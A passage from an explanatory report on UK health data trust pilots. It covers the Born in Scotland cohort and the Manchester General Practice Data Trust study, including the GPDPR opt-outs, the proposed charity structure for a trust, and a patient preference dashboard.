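Bell has also not published a conclusion on how a trust would fit into existing research governance. The University of Warwick's *About the Project* notes that a public institution usually runs a health study, though some studies have their own charity or company, or a specific law. In Born in Scotland, the university and NHS Lothian are jointly responsible, a research ethics committee has approved the methods, and a tissue bank in Edinburgh stores the samples. Trustees would add another decision-maker, and someone would have to decide whether they could overrule the others. When the pilot began, Bell believed that trusts could support this research while offering more participation and stronger safeguards. By 2025 she was promising to discuss the "opportunities and complexities" of putting them into practice.

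There is no public record that the team appointed trustees, signed a founding document, or placed any participant's data or rights under a trust. A trust was probably not operating by 2025, because the researchers described it in that year's information sheet as "a new idea that would allow people" to pool their data rights. Participants had not agreed to a trust when they joined the cohort. The University of Edinburgh did not mention one in the 2022 sheet or in its successor, *Born in Scotland in the 2020s* (2024).

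### What became of the cohort

By May 2024 more than 800 women had signed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. That June the researchers began testing a different method in NHS Lothian, enrolling newly pregnant women unless they opted out and asking for active consent only for DNA analysis and extra samples. Automatic enrolment makes a cohort larger and probably more representative, but some members may barely know they belong to it. Trustees would then be more useful, because fewer participants would be checking for themselves how their data was used, but the trustees would also find it harder to learn what participants wanted.

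The university also told participants that their data would contribute to MIREDA, a research partnership that uses routine records to study the health of mothers and infants. In a working data trust, trustees would decide whether to share data in this way.

The cohort's main grant, from the Medical Research Council, ran until 31 March 2025. *Born in Scotland in the 2020's*, an entry in the list of studies kept by the University of Edinburgh's clinical trials unit, gives the status as open, but there is no sign that the planned cohort of 100,000 has begun. Born in Scotland contributed data to the feasibility study for a UK-wide cohort, which is to recruit 30,000 families with a child born in 2026, according to the IJPDS's *How do members of the public feel about their personal data*. The oldest Born in Scotland children are now about four, so they are another ten years from the age at which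 the teenagers in the earlier studies felt ready to help decide.

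## The General Practice Data Trust

The third pilot, by a University of Manchester team, concerned the records that GPs in England keep about their patients. More than a million people had just refused to share their data, so the team already had evidence that people wanted more say over it, whereas the Brixham and Scottish teams had to find out whether anyone did.

### The opt-outs of 2021

On 12 May 2021 NHS Digital, which then ran the national health data systems in England, told GPs that it would replace its ageing system for extracting data from their records. Under the new scheme, General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR), it would collect pseudonymised data, with codes in place of names and other direct identifiers, and use it for research and to plan services. It would treat patients as having consented unless they opted out.

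GP records are unusually useful to researchers because they cover nearly the whole population and include almost every prescription, blood test, referral and diagnosis in primary care. But *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million people opted out of the scheme within a month, and NHS Digital put it on hold. In July the health minister Jo Churchill dropped the planned start date of 1 September. According to Telecare Aware's *Softly, softly*, she promised GPs that no upload would begin until patients who opted out late could have their data deleted.

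Redhead and colleagues saw the episode as an exception to the rule that people can rarely bargain over their data. The bargaining was only partial, however, because patients could refuse in large numbers but had nobody to tell NHS Digital on what terms they would have agreed, as a trustee could have done.

By January 2023 about three million people were withholding their NHS data, according to Devaney (2023), who led the pilot. The opt-out rate ranged from 4% in the North East and Yorkshire to 7% in London, and people in their thirties were the most likely to opt out. Devaney warned that this could bias research and lead to bad planning decisions. The severity of the bias depends on whether the people who opted out differ in health from those who didn't, which is hard to check without their records.

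### GP data sharing in 2026

GPDPR never started. NHS Digital's *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)*, a page last edited in February 2026, still describes the collection as under development and gives no start date. Understanding Patient Data, a British programme that studies public attitudes to health data, considers it abandoned.

Researchers can get some GP data by other routes, such as the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government research service that collects it from practices that volunteer. In *Medical Records*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Ahmed (2026) said that 2,148 of the 6,112 practices in England were contributing.

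A consent-based route to GP data has also existed since 10 February 2026. The health secretary directed NHS England, which had absorbed NHS Digital, to share GP data it already held for COVID-19 research with approved studies on other subjects, normally only for participants who have explicitly consented. In *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, Gray (2026) told NHS England's board in March that three studies were seeking approval: UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England.

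Patients can register a "Type 1" objection with their GP, which keeps their record out of such collections. Pulse's *GP patient data to be made available for research* reports that, under this arrangement, NHS England will not share the data of anyone with such an objection, even if they have agreed to take part in an approved study. For example, a UK Biobank volunteer who registered an objection in 2021 because she distrusted GPDPR would have to withdraw it before Biobank could receive her GP record. Withdrawing it would also lift the objection for the Clinical Practice Research Datalink.

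The government also wants to change who controls the records. Each GP practice is still the data controller for its own patients' records, so it decides who may use them and is legally responsible for those decisions (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026). The Health Bill of May 2026 would create a single patient record combining GP, hospital, mental health and social care data. NHS England plans to control this record, according to Pulse's *GPs will not have data controller role within NHS single patient record*. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, objects that GPs need control of the GP record to protect their patients' interests. The bill had reached its committee stage in the House of Lords by late October (Health Foundation, *Briefing*, 2026), and the government was still trying to pass it at the start of December (PoliticsHome, *The single patient record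 must have trust built into it*, 2026).

A GP data trust today would need the cooperation of thousands of practices, each free to refuse. If the bill passes, the trust might have to deal with only one national body. That would be simpler, but if that body refused, the trust could not operate anywhere.

### The Manchester study

Sarah Devaney, a specialist in healthcare law, led the study. The Initiative funded it from 1 April to 31 December 2022, the last day the pilots could spend their grants. The team wanted to learn why people had opted out, whether a data trust would change their minds, and what legal form, income and technical systems such a trust would need. It did not aim to set up a working trust.

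The university's ethics committee approved the surveys and interviews on 16 September, which left three and a half months of funding. Nobody had a central list of people who had opted out, so the team had to find them.

| Method | Who took part | How the team found them |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 184 patients and 86 GPs | Patients through social media, the local press and professional contacts; GPs through a commercial survey panel |
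| Interviews | 10 patients, 2 GPs or practice managers, and 6 others, including researchers and campaigners | Mainly from survey respondents who volunteered |
| Two online focus groups | 22 people | Newsletter of the Patients Association, a charity |

The team selected 24 people for the focus groups from 53 who expressed interest. Clinical Services Journal's *Patients happy to share data but want greater control* reports 24 participants, but Redhead and colleagues count 22, so two people probably dropped out. About half the participants had opted out or said they would have done so. A few had tried to opt out, but their attempts turned out to have failed.

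### What the patients wanted

Mistrust was the main reason for opting out, according to the Patients Association's summary in the Rural Services Network's *Research shows patients want more control* (2023). Participants doubted that the organisations involved would keep their records secure and use them only for ethical purposes. The quiet launch of GPDPR made this worse. One participant compared it to "a thief coming into the house", and others remembered care.data, an earlier scheme for collecting GP records that NHS England had abandoned. Some opted out because they had too little information to decide, but would have been happy to share their data if they had known more.

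Participants strongly supported medical research and disliked the idea of companies profiting from it, but they disagreed about what to allow. Some in the focus groups wanted no private company to see their records at all, while one interviewee could accept drug companies making money as long as the NHS got a share. A trust with one policy for everybody would therefore disappoint some of its members, which is why Delacroix and Lawrence had wanted many competing trusts.

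Most participants also wanted ongoing control over their data instead of a single all-or-nothing choice. This could mean agreeing to share data with certain types of organisation or deciding case by case, according to PIF's *Patients Association publishes GP Data Trust report*. Some wanted to hear about every use of their data and what it had achieved.

They generally liked the idea of a data trust. They wanted patients on its board alongside people with medical knowledge and experts in data security, and one thought the people whose data it held should make up most of the board. But they feared it might become one more "little silo", or have "a compliant board of trustees". The second fear is similar to van der Sloot and Keymolen's question about who would make sure trustees were loyal.

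These findings come from a small group of people who were better informed than most patients. At least 10 of the focus group participants were health or care professionals, belonged to health organisations or had similar roles, and Redhead and colleagues acknowledged that participants may have held some views more strongly than other patients do. The study therefore cannot show how many of the million people would share their data through a trust. The patient survey was larger, but Redhead and colleagues did not include its results in their article.

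The biggest gap in the pilot's research is the views of GPs. The team offered them a £50 voucher for an interview, according to the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust Pilot Project Participant Information Sheet* (2022), but most of those who were interested were too busy to take part. Some GPs had recommended that all their patients opt out of GPDPR. A trust would need practices to release the data, so opposition from GPs could make it unworkable.

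The wider public seems less familiar with the issue. In a representative survey of 1,004 people in England, Understanding Patient Data found that 61% believed a single national patient record already existed. Respondents trusted GPs most to make decisions about patient data, yet 61% preferred a nationally controlled record to one managed by GP surgeries. The question offered only those two options, so the result does not show what respondents would think of an independent trustee.

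### The case for a charity

Redhead and colleagues drew four requirements from the interviews and focus groups. Patients should have some control over who uses their data and why. Trustees should have clear responsibilities to patients. The benefits should not all go to drug companies. There should be oversight and redress if something goes wrong.

An ordinary company would not meet these requirements, because its directors must be loyal to the company, which in most cases means pursuing profit for shareholders. A company with social aims, such as Prospect Brixham, does not have to pursue profit for shareholders, but its directors must still be loyal to the company.

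Redhead and colleagues proposed a charity instead. Under English law, a charity must have only charitable purposes, such as the advancement of health, and must pursue them for the public benefit. They drafted a suitable purpose, which was to support the use of GP data for medical research and NHS planning "on terms acceptable to patients".

A traditional charitable trust has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts in its own name, which a body that licenses data would often need to do. A charitable company can, but it answers to both Companies House and the Charity Commission, the regulator of charities in England and Wales. Redhead and colleagues therefore preferred a charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), a form introduced in 2013. It can make contracts, limits its members' liability and answers only to the Charity Commission.

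In the chosen version, the association model, voting membership extends beyond the trustees. Patients, GPs and practice representatives could all join. The members could appoint trustees, remove them after a fair process, amend the constitution or close the charity. Trustees could serve limited terms and retire in rotation, which would make it harder for a few to dominate the board. They would usually be unpaid and would oversee the staff who ran the trust day to day.

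The trustees could delegate decisions on access and fees to committees that include patients and outside experts, as long as at least one trustee sits on each. If a drug company asked for the records of people with diabetes, the committee could charge it more than a university would pay, require it to publish its results, and ask for a licence that lets the NHS use any resulting invention. The trustees could review the decision, and members who thought the committee too generous to companies could vote for different trustees.

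The fees would pay for maintaining the data and the systems that protect it. This is one answer to Blankertz and Specht's question about who would fund a trustee who is not allowed to profit from the data. But the highest fees would come from companies, and some participants did not want companies to have any access, so a board that respected their wishes would have to find the money elsewhere.

Redhead and colleagues also thought the Charity Commission would probably lack the resources to supervise a body this large and complex. They suggested making it an exempt charity, like most English universities, so that it would follow charity law but have a different regulator. NHS England was a possible regulator, but they noted that it had lost public confidence over GPDPR. If NHS England also takes control of the single patient record, it would be supervising the body meant to bargain with it.

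The exemption is also hard to combine with the founders' choice of a CIO, because a CIO comes into existence only when the Charity Commission registers it, and exempt charities do not register. The founders might have to use a charitable company instead or ask for special legislation. In any case, they would need new regulations for the exemption, so a trust meant to represent patients would depend on the government for its legal status.

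### Whom the charity would serve

In the Initiative's model, trustees owe undivided loyalty to the people who pooled their data or rights. This charity's trustees would instead owe it to the general public, because Redhead and colleagues define the beneficiaries as everyone who might gain from the research. Patients who contributed data would be a small part of that group.

The two duties would often lead to the same decision, but not always. If a company wanted GP records to develop an early test for dementia, and most of the contributing patients objected to the company, a trustee who served only those patients would have to refuse. A charity trustee would have to consider everyone who might benefit from the test. The phrase "on terms acceptable to patients" would give the objectors some protection, but it does not specify which patients count or how the trustees should find out what those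 patients accept.

Voting would help contributors only in part, since membership would be optional for them and open to non-contributors. Members of a CIO must also vote in the way they honestly believe will best further its purposes, so a patient could not properly vote for a trustee just because he had promised to look after her interests. Contributors would also find it harder to go to court, since anyone suing over how an English charity is run generally needs permission first.

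Contributors could still withdraw their data, so trustees who ignored them could lose much of the data they managed. The events of 2021 suggest that patients would use this check. It is cruder than a duty of loyalty, because a patient who leaves the only GP data trust also gives up the chance to support research through it.

The participants might not mind the wider duty, because several said they wanted to share their data to help other people or to give something back to the NHS. A charity suits that motive. The founders could not easily restrict the charity's benefits to contributors anyway, because it might then fail the public benefit test.

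### The data systems and the preference dashboard

A trustee's decisions have no effect unless the computer systems that hold the records carry them out. The team considered either transferring data from GP systems to a central store or leaving it where it was and making sure that each holder acted on the patient's preferences. Devaney announced a second report and an animation on these systems for spring 2023. The University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Pilot Study* lists an animation on data flows and a final report, but no copy of either has been found, so it is unclear which arrangement the team recommended.

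The researchers continued their work after the Initiative's grant ended. *Health data education is the key to unlocking the benefits* (Bowden, Devaney and Cunningham, 2024) credits the Omidyar Group, an American philanthropic network, with funding the second phase, while the University of Manchester names the Data Empowerment Fund as the funder.

They used this money to build a prototype dashboard on which patients could choose which types of research to support. After a project finished, the patients whose data it had used would learn what it had achieved. An audit log would list each request for their data and whether it succeeded. The UK Biobank volunteer could use such a system to support Biobank and still refuse other uses.

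The team tested the dashboard in two focus groups with members of useMYdata, a patient group that supports the use of health data in research. The members welcomed the feedback and the extra control but doubted that most people knew enough to choose well. Someone might refuse to share data for fear that insurers would get it, without knowing about the safeguards, or exclude all companies without realising what part they play in developing treatments. Because the members supported data sharing, they may have been quicker than others to see a refusal as a mistake.

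Their doubt also supports having trustees, because a dashboard leaves every decision to the patient. A trust could combine a dashboard with trustees by treating patients' settings as limits and letting the trustees judge individual projects within them. Bowden and colleagues instead called for a vast public education campaign, starting in schools.

Education could correct some errors. For instance, a patient might change her mind on learning that NHS Digital states it never shares patient data for insurance purposes. But many people in the first phase's focus groups knew the health system well and still did not trust it with their records. They objected to private profit because of their values, and more information about data security would not resolve that objection.
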